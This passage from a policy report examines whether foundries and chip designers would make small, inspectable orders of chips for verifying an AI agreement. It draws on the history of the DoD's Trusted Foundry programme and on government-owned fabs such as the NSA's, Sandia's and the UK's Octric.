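The DoD buys about 1% of the world's chips or less, spread over many designs. The National Academies report that attempts to pool orders have largely failed. Even pooled orders were too small, and they often didn't meet the military's unusual requirements. The National Academies blame the nature of the market rather than bad decisions by the DoD, and advise the DoD to accept that its orders will stay small and varied. They also warn it not to impose barriers that would make American fabs less competitive. A foundry might well consider a permanent team of inspectors such a barrier.

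The DoD has done better with compound semiconductors, chips made from materials such as gallium nitride for uses like radar. It has many suppliers to choose from, and they typically use 6-inch wafers, half the diameter of standard wafers. The DoD has supported this production at a cost and scale that suit the suppliers. Those lines can't make AI accelerators, but their record suggests that a small buyer should look for a fab whose usual orders are not much bigger than its own.

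### How full TSMC is

TSMC has about 70% of the foundry market and cannot keep up with demand. In July 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the capacity shortage was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*, 2026). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and advanced packaging capacity were all still short, and that Nvidia and Apple were taking most of it.

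The shortage may last for years. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC will need at least two years to catch up with demand. The Korean newspaper Chosun, cited in PC Gamer's *TSMC is reportedly sold out until 2028*, reports that customers have already reserved the output of a fourth plant in Arizona, which TSMC had not begun to build and which is due to start mass production by 2030.

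Maruccia reports in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only* that TSMC favours a small group of "loyal" clients, while many companies cannot secure production at all. Even Broadcom, which designs accelerators for some of the largest technology companies, has struggled to increase its volumes. Chen reports that Amazon's chip division got more 3-nanometre capacity as it sent more AI chip designs for manufacture. TSMC seems to reward customers who will place bigger orders later, and a verifier who wants a single order of a thousand chips can't promise that.

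A small buyer could probably still get an ordinary chip made if it was willing to wait. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines process 250 wafers in little more than an hour, and the company already runs shared wafers for customers who need far fewer. The buyer might have to go through a design-service firm such as Taiwan's Global Unichip, which would give another company access to the design. The shortage matters more for orders that need special treatment, because TSMC can fill its fabs without them.

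A verifier could offer to pay more for wafers. In the earlier example, 10,000 accelerators cost $535 million in total, so paying ten times the normal wafer price would add $45 million, or about 8%. Nvidia could still outbid the verifier, because the 40 accelerators from one wafer would sell for $1.2 million at $30,000 each, although Nvidia would also need memory and packaging to turn extra wafers into finished products. A high bid also might not secure much capacity, because foundries allocate most of it through long-term relationships rather than auctions.

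### Intel wants customers but is short of capacity

Intel built its factories mainly for its own processors and now wants to make chips for other companies too. Its foundry division had revenue of $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but only $293 million, or 5%, came from outside customers, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). A $5 million wafer order would have added nearly 2% to that outside revenue. The division lost $2.1 billion that quarter. Its revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the third quarter, but Intel (2026) also recorded $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions, so most of the foundry's work was still internal. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Intel's programmes for outside customers as unfinished.

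In July 2026 the network security company Fortinet became the first foundry customer for Intel 4, a manufacturing process that is a few years old, with an order for a firewall chip (James, 2026, *Fortinet becomes Intel 4's first foundry customer, following firewall ASIC deal*). Firewalls inspect network traffic, so this chip is closer to a network recorder than most commercial products are. Intel describes the deal as part of a plan to sell custom chips, in which it offers design help and ready-made circuit blocks as well as manufacturing.

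That service would suit a small buyer without a large design team. But it puts design and manufacturing in the same company, which makes it easier to hide a Trojan. The comparison with Fortinet is also imperfect, because Fortinet sells firewalls around the world and probably needs many more chips than a verifier would. Intel has said nothing about the deal to suggest that outsiders will inspect production.

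On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference in Austin that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process in production. Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* adds that the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production (early, low-volume runs to find and fix defects) in June. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) reports that Intel has not named the customer, disclosed the size of the deal, or confirmed it in a press release or filing. An October 2025 report said Intel was making an AI chip for Microsoft on 18A or 18A-P. If the customer is Microsoft or Apple, the deal gives little evidence of how Intel would treat a small buyer.

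Tan also said that about 70% of the chips on an 18A wafer now work. He didn't say how big those chips are, which matters a lot for an accelerator. If they are about 100 square millimetres, the earlier simple model of random defects implies that only 6% of chips eight times as large would be defect-free. Making 10,000 accelerators would then take about 2,700 wafers instead of 250. The real number would be lower, because designers can reduce the waste by switching off faulty parts of a chip or using smaller chiplets. Still, a buyer should ask for the yield on large chips before assuming that the wafer bill is negligible.

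Intel needs customers, but its immediate priority is to make more of its own Xeon server processors, and an outside order could compete with those. Demand for PCs is falling, though, and Blackwood (2026), in *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*, reports that Intel expects the slump to continue through at least the first half of 2027. Intel makes both PC and server chips on its 18A process, so the slump might free some capacity. Blackwood also notes that Intel named no new high-volume outside customer for 14A, its next process, in its third-quarter results, so it will probably still be looking for customers in 2027.

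The US government also has reason to expect Intel's cooperation because it owns about a tenth of the company. The Daily Upside's *Brightening Prospects for Intel’s Foundry Drive Stock Gains* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged executives at other companies to work with Intel before several of them struck deals. Intel is also the manufacturer for Secure Enclave, the US programme for making sensitive chips. These ties help if the US wants an accelerator for classified work, but they would make an Intel-made chip harder for China to trust.

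### Samsung, Rapidus and the older fabs

Samsung should be more flexible than TSMC because it has only 7% of the foundry market, according to Chosun. But its spare capacity may not last. The Daily Upside reports that AMD, BYD, Google and Tesla have all approached Samsung about making chips, and any of them could order far more than a verifier would.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government backing, has built its business plan around fast delivery and smaller orders. It processes wafers one at a time, while other fabs process them in batches for some steps. This gives it more data on each wafer, which might help inspectors as well as engineers. Rapidus aims to begin mass production at 2 nanometres in 2027, but it has no record of making such chips in quantity. A new fab also has to change its process often to fix problems, so the early years might be the worst time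 to invite inspectors in.

Buyers have more foundries to choose from at older nodes. GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018 and concentrates on older and specialised ones. Its Malta fab already has DoD accreditation. SkyWater, a smaller American foundry, has long earned much of its revenue by charging customers for engineering work, so it has less reason to dislike an order that needs a lot of that work but few wafers.

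Some foundries are also used to outside security checks. TSMC and GlobalFoundries have both let auditors certify sites that make chips for products such as bank cards and passports. The auditors mainly check that the site protects its customers' secrets, and they don't publish the foundry's process or compare every chip with its layout. But a foundry that admits such auditors for commercial reasons might also admit a neutral authority on similar terms. It would be much more reluctant to admit engineers from a rival state.

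### Would Nvidia add features or open its designs?

Accelerator designers such as Nvidia and AMD have no production lines for inspectors to interrupt. Their main concerns would be losing engineers' time, delaying the next product and disclosing their designs. An order for 10,000 accelerators at $30,000–40,000 each would be worth $300–400 million, less than 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Helping the buyer would make little financial sense if it delayed a mainstream product by even a few days.

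Nvidia makes special versions when the market is large enough. After the US restricted exports to China, it designed several slower accelerators to fit the rules, including the H20. When the US required a licence for the H20 in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, more than ten times the value of a 10,000-chip order. Some export versions differed from the standard product mainly in having features switched off or slowed down. A verification feature that needs only new firmware would be similarly easy to supply, while one that needs new circuits would have to wait for the next chip.

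Nvidia has also added security features when many customers wanted them. The H100 was its first GPU with confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it and lets the chip sign a statement about its configuration. Cloud customers who handle medical or financial data had an obvious use for these features.

Nvidia resists features that would let someone else control its chips. In August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible backdoors in the H20, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that kill switches and backdoors would give attackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. It would be easier to persuade Nvidia to accept a feature that only reports what a chip has done than one that can block its work. Nvidia later decided to require tracking software at some overseas cloud companies, which suggests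 that it will go further when its access to export markets is at stake.

Designers have been willing to open small parts of their chips. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began developing Caliptra, the open-source security block that could serve as the basis of a guarantee processor. Caliptra checks that a chip has started with approved firmware. Such a block gives no company much of an advantage over the others, so they lose little by sharing it. Nvidia published the source code of some of its GPU driver software in the same year, but kept the hardware design and much of the firmware secret. Neither example suggests that a large designer would show an inspector the full layout of its accelerator.

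Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have a conflict of interest. They design accelerators partly for their own data centres, so under an AI agreement they might be building the hardware that checks their own work. A smaller designer could be easier to deal with. Tenstorrent, which sells accelerators and licenses its designs, agreed in 2024 to license technology to a Japanese research centre for an accelerator that Rapidus would make. That project was unrelated to verification, but a buyer could seek a similar licence that includes the right to show the design to inspectors. Such a chip would have fewer users than an Nvidia one, so the buyer would need to plan for more software work.

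### What each type of order would need

A simple security chip on an older node is the easiest order to place. The seven wafers for 4,000 recorders would bring the foundry only about $30,000, so the buyer would have to pay separately for the inspection. A fee of $1 million would add $250 to each recorder, which is small compared with the $12,800 estimated earlier. The million guarantee processors would need about 1,700 wafers and bring the foundry more than $7 million, making them a more attractive order, especially with repeat purchases. Before signing, the buyer would have to settle how much of the layout and process the foundry will disclose, because the buyer will have little bargaining power after paying for the masks.

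A buyer who wants a variant of a commercial accelerator must first persuade its designer to make one. Nvidia or AMD might add a feature if other customers would pay for it, or if a government made it a condition of selling in a large market. For one small buyer, they would probably change the firmware at most. The designer already has foundry capacity, so the buyer would not have to secure its own, but the designer would almost certainly refuse to give a rival state the complete design. This kind of order therefore suits a government that trusts the designer, or a system that uses ordinary accelerators under a trusted controller.

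A completely new verifiable accelerator is the least likely to find a willing maker. TSMC has little reason to accept inspectors for an order that would occupy its 3-nanometre lines for about an hour. Intel and Rapidus have more to gain from a new customer, so one of them might try if a government paid for dedicated engineers and lost production. The government could also use legal powers to put a defence order ahead of commercial ones. But neither money nor legal priority would make a foundry's process secrets less valuable, and commercial customers don't ask it to risk exposing them to a rival. The foundry would have to take that risk if a rival had to verify the accelerator, but not if only the government ordering the chip had to trust it.

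## What happened when the Pentagon relied on one commercial supplier?

For two decades, the DoD got secure custom chips in small numbers from one commercial supplier at a time, probably for less than modernising a government fab would have cost. But the supplier's business decisions disrupted the arrangement in 2014 and 2018, and the DoD had no replacement ready either time. The DoD also fell further behind the newest process nodes, though a second supplier might not have prevented that.

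### Why the DoD chose IBM

In the early 2000s, the National Security Agency (NSA) made some of its custom chips in its own fab. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) puts the initial cost of updating that fab at $1.7 billion, more than the NSA could afford. Meanwhile, fewer and fewer American companies could make advanced chips in the United States.

*A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) reports that in 2003 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The DoD and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme the next year. The NSA created the Trusted Access Program Office to run it and signed a contract with IBM, the only US-based company that could make leading-edge chips under the required security. In 2008 the office offered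 customers guaranteed access, low-volume production and the ability to make designs classified up to secret.

### How the DoD paid for access

The contract was "take or pay", which normally means the customer owes an agreed sum even if it orders less than that sum would buy. It ran for one year at a time, with ten options to renew. The DoD's central budget and the NSA split the cost almost equally. They planned to spend a total of $549 million from 2005 to 2011, or about $78 million a year.

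This money also paid for secure communications equipment, for changes that would let IBM's fab in East Fishkill, New York, do classified work, and for maintenance there and at IBM's fab in Vermont. The DoD chose which weapons and communications programmes were critical enough to take part, and supplied the finished chips to them as government property.

A single contract let the office pool orders from across the government, so programmes didn't have to negotiate separately. The House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015), the record of a hearing, says that 139 programmes were using the foundry by 2015. But pooling didn't make the DoD a large customer. It was spending only about $65 million a year on trusted services from all its suppliers. Even if all of that had gone to one foundry, it would have come to an average of less than $500,000 a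 year per programme.

A programme could also buy a whole prototype run for itself. In 2016 the Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Prototype Runs* guaranteed at least two wafers to a customer who paid the full cost. DoD officials told the committee that a chip of 12 square millimetres could cost less than $290 in a dedicated run, or over $3,300 in a shared run on an advanced node. They said a commercial customer with an equally small order would pay about the same. The high prices therefore came mostly from the small quantities, although the central budget also covered some of the security costs.

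### The 2012 rule

From 2006 the DoD accredited other companies as trusted suppliers, mainly for older processes. Blessing notes that accreditation gave these companies a better chance of winning contracts but didn't guarantee them any business.

In November 2012 the DoD issued Instruction 5200.44, which required its programmes to use accredited suppliers for custom military chips. For leading-edge chips, that meant IBM, which was free to leave the business.

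Accredited suppliers reported more interest from customers after the rule took effect. But Blessing found that the DoD often waived the requirement to save money or time, and that it has never published clear thresholds for how trustworthy a chip must be. Since February 2024, a programme has needed approval from the head of its military service or agency to buy from an unaccredited supplier. Programmes with waivers depended less on one foundry, but they lost the protection that accreditation offers.

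### IBM leaves the business

In October 2014 IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries. Andre Gudger, then the DoD official responsible for the defence industrial base, told the committee that IBM had expected to lose about $750 million a year by keeping them. That was more than eleven times the DoD's annual spending on all trusted suppliers, so doubling the DoD's orders would have offset little of the loss. Gudger also said the government had no power to make a company stay in a business that was losing money.

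The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already been examining the arrangement. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015) reported that the DoD had 64 accredited suppliers in August 2014, 16 of which could make chips. Only IBM offered the leading-edge technology the DoD needed. GAO counted anything at 90 nanometres or below as leading-edge, a broad definition given that Intel was starting to sell 14-nanometre processors. Industry officials said contractors made little use of the other accredited suppliers, mainly because those suppliers lacked the right technology.

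Mak found that the DoD's strategy covered hidden changes and leaked designs, but not the risk of depending on a single source. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had called for urgent action on chip supply, but the DoD began to assess alternatives only after IBM's announcement. One congressman said the trade press had by then been reporting rumours of a sale for about three years. GAO found that the DoD had no near-term alternative by that point.

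Of the 139 programmes using the foundry, 120 required a trusted source. Gudger told the committee that losing access would cost the DoD more than $1 billion, but DoD officials later put the figure in the hundreds of millions in a written answer. A chip layout drawn for one company's process usually won't work on another's, and defence contractors told GAO that redesigning their chips for another foundry would take years and cost at least millions of dollars.

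GlobalFoundries completed the purchase in July 2015. The DoD transferred IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary and gave the fabs interim accreditation. The contract was IBM's second, signed about two years earlier, and again ran for one year at a time with ten options to renew. IBM had been the only bidder, and a DoD official said those were the terms IBM was willing to accept.

Because GlobalFoundries belonged to an Abu Dhabi state fund, the DoD added rules on visitors, exports and business partnerships, and a unit of IBM continued to oversee security. The DoD also asked its agencies to budget for lifetime purchases of the chips most at risk. Mak doubted that access would last even another year, but GlobalFoundries kept supplying the DoD. Foreign ownership turned out to be manageable, but the new owner could also change its plans, which was a more lasting problem.

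### GlobalFoundries stops at 12 nanometres

In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes newer than 12 nanometres, a decision that Blessing says caught the DoD off guard. The next year the company agreed to sell the East Fishkill fab to ON Semiconductor, another American chip maker.

GlobalFoundries had a third American fab, in Malta, New York, but preparing it for sensitive military work took years. The Capital Region Chamber's *U.S. Department of Defense Partners with GLOBALFOUNDRIES to Manufacture Secure Chips* (2021) announced that Malta would make 45-nanometre chips for the DoD, starting deliveries in 2023. The DoD provided $117 million for this supply in 2022 and accredited the fab in May 2023, about four years after the East Fishkill sale. GlobalFoundries was already running Malta as a commercial fab, so bringing in a new supplier would probably have taken longer.

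In September 2023 the DoD awarded the company a new ten-year contract, which GlobalFoundries (2023) describes as the third in a row, counting those that began with IBM. The DoD can spend up to $3.1 billion under the contract but isn't obliged to spend that much, and the initial award was only $17.3 million. Spending the full amount would average $310 million a year, nearly five times what the DoD was spending on trusted services in 2015.

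### Was the limit 90 nanometres or 12?

The National Academies say that if the DoD had started building an AI supercomputer with its own chips around 2018, its security rules would have restricted it to a 90-nanometre process. Blessing puts the limit after 2018 at 12 nanometres. The difference matters for AI because chip makers introduced 90-nanometre processes in the early 2000s, while Nvidia's V100, a leading AI accelerator in 2018, used a 12-nanometre one.

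This is probably partly because GlobalFoundries sold some processes that the DoD had not yet cleared for its most sensitive chips. The table shows the company's three American fabs before it sold East Fishkill. The first two dates come from Vermont Business Magazine's *GlobalFoundries gets $3.1 billion, 10-year 'Trusted Supplier' contract for secure chip manufacturing*.

| Fab | Processes | When the DoD first trusted it |
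|---|---|---|
| Burlington, Vermont | 350 to 90 nm | 2003 |
| East Fishkill, New York | 90 to 22 nm | Soon after Burlington |
| Malta, New York | 14 and 12 nm | May 2023 |

In 2018, GlobalFoundries could make 12-nanometre chips in the United States, but not at an accredited fab. A DoD programme might have been able to order them with a waiver, or under the less strict rules for export-controlled products. When the DoD accredited the Malta fab, the department's director of microelectronics said in the GlobalFoundries announcement that this would give it the most advanced process available from any accredited supplier.

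The 90-nanometre figure matches the newest process at Burlington, but it seems to understate what the programme as a whole could make. East Fishkill was also a trusted fab, and GAO said in 2015 that the former IBM factories had processes below 90 nanometres. The National Academies don't give a source for their figure. The limit for accredited work in 2018 was probably one of East Fishkill's newer processes, between 90 and 22 nanometres.

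Even with access to a newer process, the DoD would have had to pay for the design of an AI chip. At the 2015 hearing, a Navy engineer cited an estimate that designing a custom chip at 10 nanometres would cost more than $300 million. That was more than four years of the DoD's spending on trusted services, and he said few defence programmes could afford it.

### What the DoD got for its money

The programme supplied chips to well over a hundred programmes whose orders were too small to interest most foundries, and it could make classified designs on a commercial production line. It continued through a change of owner and the sale of a fab. Electronic Design's *GlobalFoundries Strikes Supply Deal for U.S.-Made Military Chips* describes GlobalFoundries as one of the few American companies able to make advanced defence chips in large quantities.

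It is harder to tell how much security the programme added. Nobody has conclusively documented a Trojan in its chips, but nobody has in ordinary chips either. The programme did reduce the number of people who could see or alter a sensitive design, which is a benefit even if nobody was trying to attack it.

If the DoD and the NSA spent what they planned up to 2011, and the DoD then spent $65 million a year until 2023, the total was about $1.3 billion. The DoD also hired IBM to run secure production inside the foundry contractor's fabs, a deal worth $275 million according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IBM to provide trusted and secure integrated circuit manufacturing to U.S. military*. That brings the total to about $1.6 billion, slightly less than the NSA's estimate for the first upgrade of its own fab, which it would also have had to run and keep upgrading. But some of the programme's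 customers paid for their own production runs, so the commercial route may have cost more than this.

The separate security contract helps estimate what a trusted production line costs. Washington Technology's *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract* (2024) describes its successor, a ten-year contract that runs alongside the 2023 manufacturing contract and has a ceiling about 19% as high. But AFCEA's *Department of Defense Contracts Semiconductors* shows that IBM's first orders came to $27 million, well above the $17.3 million initially awarded to GlobalFoundries. A secure line costs money to staff and equip before it makes many chips, so a buyer of a few thousand network recorders would do much better to share an existing line than to set one up.

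### One supplier or a difficult market?

IBM left and GlobalFoundries stopped at 12 nanometres more because of the market than the contract. Both companies depended on commercial customers, and the DoD's orders were far too small to change either decision. A second supplier would have faced the same rising costs and taken some of the DoD's orders, leaving each company with less reason to stay.

Depending on one supplier did make these decisions much more disruptive. In its 2006 budget, the DoD planned to buy the rights to its suppliers' manufacturing processes so that another fab could make the chips if necessary. In 2015, it was still working with GlobalFoundries to transfer some of those rights. Intel and Samsung also had advanced fabs in the United States that year, but neither was in the programme.

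Keeping a second source ready for every chip would have been expensive, because each design would have needed a new set of masks and changes to suit another process. The DoD could have done this for its most important chips and bought lifetime supplies of others. GAO concluded that earlier investment in alternatives might have reduced the risk. Investing earlier would also have spread the cost over a decade, instead of leaving the DoD to find the money quickly.

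Some of the damage came from the DoD's own rules. The National Academies argue that the programme tied the DoD to fabs that had fallen behind, and cut it off from modern circuit designs and manufacturing. They cite a billion-dollar project to build a jam-resistant satellite-navigation system. The engineers finished the design quickly, but then spent years dealing with regulations to justify using American facilities. More accredited suppliers might have made that easier, only if they had the right technology.

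### The position in 2026

GlobalFoundries is in the fourth year of its ten-year contract, and the Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Foundry Prototype Runs* still names it as the foundry. As far as public sources show, the programme's newest accredited process is still 12 nanometres. For anything newer, the DoD has turned to Intel and to evidence-based assurance. Blessing warns that the DoD is no better prepared for a change of plan at Intel than it was for one at IBM or GlobalFoundries.

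A 12-nanometre process should be advanced enough for the simple chips in a cross-checking system, so the US could probably make its own side's chips through the existing programme. An accelerator for classified work made on the same process would use manufacturing technology about as advanced as that of Nvidia's 2017 chips.

A verification project could also avoid some of the DoD's supply problems by buying all its chips at once. DoD officials told the committee that stockpiling rarely works for military electronics, because the department uses thousands of different parts and many become obsolete before anyone needs them. A verifier, however, might need only one or two simple designs, on a few wafers. For a small extra cost, it could order several times as many chips as it needed, and it would then need a second supplier only if it had to change the design.

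## What do government-owned and specialised defence fabs show?

Governments and defence companies have kept small fabs running for decades, mostly by sticking to old processes or by making chips that ordinary fabs don't offer. No publicly known fab of this kind has kept up with the newest commercial processes. Such a fab could probably make some of the simplest chips for verifying an AI agreement, but not an accelerator.

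### The NSA's own fab

In the early 1980s the NSA decided it needed its own fab, because companies that could make high-quality custom chips didn't want to meet its security requirements and delivery schedules. The fab, called the Special Processing Laboratory, opened at Fort Meade, Maryland, in 1990. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995) puts the cost of building and equipping it at about $125 million.

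Blessing says the American chip maker National Semiconductor ran the fab, but the Inspector General says the NSA took over from the company in January 1991. National Semiconductor kept supplying equipment and manufacturing technology, so its staff may have stayed on under the NSA's control.

The Inspector General found that the NSA was underusing the fab because its managers hadn't considered making unclassified chips there. A few years later, Rhea's *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* reported that the agency was looking for outside customers. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia had already placed orders. The fab usually delivered in 12 weeks, or in three for special orders.

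By then the fab was starting about 1,000 wafers a month and making about 450,000 chips a year, with about 150 designs in production at once, so it could evidently handle many small orders. Each design averaged about 80 wafers and 3,000 chips a year, not far from the 4,000 network recorders in the earlier example.

The fab couldn't keep up with newer processes. In the late 1990s it was making chips with features of 500 to 1,000 nanometres, while Intel was selling 250-nanometre processors. The DoD later estimated that a first upgrade would cost $1.7 billion, nearly 14 times the fab's original cost. Spread over ten years at 12,000 wafers a year, the upgrade would have added about $14,000 to the cost of each wafer, excluding staff and materials. The equivalent figure for the original investment is about $1,000.

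Buying from IBM was cheaper. The Department of Defense (DoD) and the NSA budgeted $62 million for the IBM contract in fiscal year 2006, and the DoD reported that the contract yielded over 10,000 production wafers. That is around $6,000 a wafer, although some customers also paid for their own runs. The NSA planned to keep its own fab open at least through that year. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports that the fab eventually closed because upgrades had become too expensive.

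A Defense Science Board task force later considered whether the DoD should own a trusted foundry. According to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*, the task force concluded that the capital cost made this infeasible and recommended finding ways to use commercial foundries without relying exclusively on trust.

### A low-volume fab that nobody bought

The DoD also tried to make small fabs cheaper. In 1988 its research agency and the Air Force hired Texas Instruments to develop flexible ways of making custom chips in small numbers. They expected a fab using these methods to produce up to 50,000 chips a year and cost about $30 million, compared with $175 million for a conventional fab.

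Three government organisations considered buying such a fab, and none did. One, a depot at McClellan Air Force Base in Sacramento, had bought about 200 custom chips in the 1993 fiscal year for $250,000, or $1,250 each. At that volume, a $30 million fab would have cost the depot $15,000 a chip over ten years for the fab alone. A depot in Utah found that FPGAs, at about $200 each, met its needs more cheaply.

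The Inspector General estimated that all DoD organisations had directly bought fewer than 8,000 custom chips that year, less than a sixth of what one of these fabs could make. Total military demand was larger, because most chips reached the DoD already mounted on circuit boards. The Air Force replied that it had only ever meant to spread the methods through industry, not to build fabs for the DoD. That effort had some success, since many American companies were using the programme's ideas for heating wafers quickly.

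A cheaper fab would help a verifier only if the verifier had enough orders to fill it. Seven wafers of today's standard size would be enough for 4,000 small recorder chips. On the NSA's production line, seven wafers would have taken up about five hours of a month's capacity.

### Sandia and the Defense Microelectronics Activity

Sandia makes chips for nuclear weapons at its MESA complex in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The US Department of Energy owns the complex, and a contractor operates it. *Trusted Foundry* (Lovejoy, 2011) describes a 400,000-square-foot site with more than 650 staff, who do research, design and packaging as well as fabrication. By then, the fab had delivered several thousand custom chips for weapons and satellites.

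Those chips used a 350-nanometre process, which Intel had introduced in the mid-1990s. Sandia National Laboratories says the fab specialises in small orders of highly reliable chips that withstand radiation. Some have to keep working after a nearby nuclear explosion, and Lovejoy says other potential suppliers don't offer such chips.

Sandia avoided the NSA's problem by having IBM make the chips it designed when it needed a newer process. By the 2010 fiscal year, Sandia had designed 30 chips for IBM's 130- to 45-nanometre processes. Lovejoy valued this access but listed dependence on IBM as a drawback. Three years later, IBM announced that it was leaving the business.

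DMEA, the agency that accredits trusted suppliers, has a small fab at McClellan that supplies chips the military still needs but companies no longer want to make. It licenses manufacturing processes from companies. According to the Department of Defense, the companies keep the right to bid first on any order, and DMEA makes the chips only if industry "cannot or will not". Because the government owns and operates the fab, a company doesn't have to hand its process to a competitor.

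The cost of DMEA's fab is hard to separate from the agency's other spending. The Defense Logistics Agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) requested $72.1 million for DMEA's technology programme in the 2015 fiscal year, but $27.2 million of that was for the Trusted Foundry programme. In 2008 the DoD planned to develop special equipment for making "extremely small quantities" of chips with processes it had archived.

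A verifier could copy this licensing model. Disclosing an old process would hurt its owner less than disclosing the 3-nanometre process would hurt TSMC, so the owner might sell a government the right to show the old process to foreign inspectors. DMEA's existing licences probably don't allow that, because they depend on the agency keeping the process secret.

### Chips that withstand radiation

Radiation can change the data in a chip or permanently damage the chip. A manufacturer can protect against this by altering the process, for example by building the transistors on a layer of insulator, but this needs a specialised fab. A designer can protect a chip without one, using a mostly ordinary process, by spacing out sensitive parts or including several copies of a circuit.

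Honeywell's specialised fab in Plymouth, Minnesota, makes radiation-hardened chips at 150 nanometres. BAE Systems sells the RAD750, a hardened version of a commercial processor from the 1990s. A computer board built around it costs about $200,000 or more. NASA still used the RAD750 in the Perseverance Mars rover, which launched in 2020. For a later processor, BAE used IBM's 45-nanometre process instead of a fab of its own.

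The defence company Northrop Grumman divides its work in a similar way. It buys the most advanced chips from commercial companies and keeps its own fab for orders that those companies can't or don't want to fill. Defense Daily reports that the fab supports 130 federal programmes, including ones that need high power, unusual frequencies or resistance to radiation.

SkyWater serves defence and commercial customers from sites in Minnesota, Florida and Texas. In 2019 the DoD agreed to invest up to $170 million in SkyWater, mainly to develop radiation-hardened chips at 90 nanometres. The quantum computing company IonQ now owns SkyWater. The Quantum Computing Report dates the purchase to 31 July 2026, and Verdict's *IonQ closes SkyWater acquisition* values it at about $1.8 billion.

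Little has changed so far for defence customers. IonQ says SkyWater will keep its name, its Category 1A accreditation and its chief executive, Thomas Sonderman. Sonderman told investors that customers' access and the protection of their designs would stay the same, according to Manufacturing Dive. IonQ is an American company, so the DoD avoids the foreign-ownership rules it had to apply to GlobalFoundries.

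IonQ bought SkyWater to speed up its own quantum computers, so the longer-term risk is that it could give its own chips priority when capacity is short. Competing quantum companies, such as D-Wave, have also used SkyWater and might not want a rival to make their chips. If enough commercial customers left, the remaining ones would have to cover more of the fabs' fixed costs.

### When a government buys a failing fab

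The loss of commercial customers led the British government to buy a fab in Newton Aycliffe, in north-east England. According to Silicon UK's *Government Nationalises One Of UK's Last Semiconductor Factories*, the site was at risk of closure after Apple reportedly stopped using it as a supplier. SpaceDaily describes it as the only secure site in Britain that can make gallium arsenide chips, which the military uses in fighter jets and other equipment.

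The Ministry of Defence bought the fab from the American company Coherent in September 2024 and renamed it Octric. Evertiq's *UK buys chip factory for $27 million to secure military supply* estimates the price at £20 million and says the purchase was expected to save 100 skilled jobs. The ministry has since pledged £200 million over ten years. Clarke, in *UK's Octric Semiconductor to get £200 million boost*, says this includes the purchase price, while Power Electronics World's *MoD to put £200m into UK compound semi fab* calls it further investment. Either way, the government is committing about as much each year as it paid for the whole fab. Clarke adds that the government is open to sharing ownership with other investors.

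Buying a fab in trouble is therefore a cheap way to start, but the owner still has to replace the lost orders or pay for the unused capacity. Octric plans to add gallium nitride chips for radar and power electronics, which could bring in other customers.

India has owned a fab for much longer. Its Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali makes 180-nanometre chips, including processors for the country's space rockets. A fire destroyed the original fab in 1989 and stopped production for years. State ownership protects a buyer from a company changing its plans, but a buyer that relies on one fab can still lose its whole supply if that fab fails.

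The fabs for which enough is public compare as follows.

| Fab | Owner | Process | Main defence or space product | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Processing Laboratory | NSA | 1,000 to 500 nm in the late 1990s | Classified and obsolete chips | Closed |
| MESA | US Department of Energy | 350 nm | Nuclear-weapon chips | Operating |
| DMEA's fab | DoD | Old processes under licence | Obsolete military chips | Operating |
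| SkyWater | IonQ | Older nodes, including 90 nm | Radiation-hardened chips | Sold in 2026 |
| Octric | UK Ministry of Defence | Gallium arsenide | Chips for military aircraft | Nationalised in 2024 |
| Semi-Conductor Laboratory | Indian government | 180 nm | Processors for space rockets | Operating |

### Why radar chips are different from digital ones

The DoD's success with compound semiconductors, such as gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, began with needs that commercial products mostly don't share. According to the National Academies, military radar, communications and jamming equipment uses unusual frequencies and power levels, so the DoD paid for new materials to suit them.

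The National Academies say a new material typically takes about a decade to get from invention to manufacturing. Blessing traces DARPA's support for gallium arsenide and similar materials to a programme begun in 1987, and its main push on gallium nitride to one begun in 2001.

A radar chip gets much of its performance from its material, so its manufacturer can do well with small wafers and relatively old equipment. Digital chips have improved mainly because manufacturers have made transistors smaller, which requires new equipment every few years. Only companies with huge sales can afford it. The DoD also uses digital chips for much the same purpose as commercial customers do, storing and processing a lot of data quickly, so a small supplier would have to compete with TSMC for its orders.

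The National Academies conclude that neither the DoD nor its suppliers can maintain dedicated state-of-the-art fabs for small orders. They advise the DoD to adopt new commercial processes as soon as they become available. They also warn that the DoD's strength in compound semiconductors applies to a shrinking share of its equipment, because military systems are becoming more digital.

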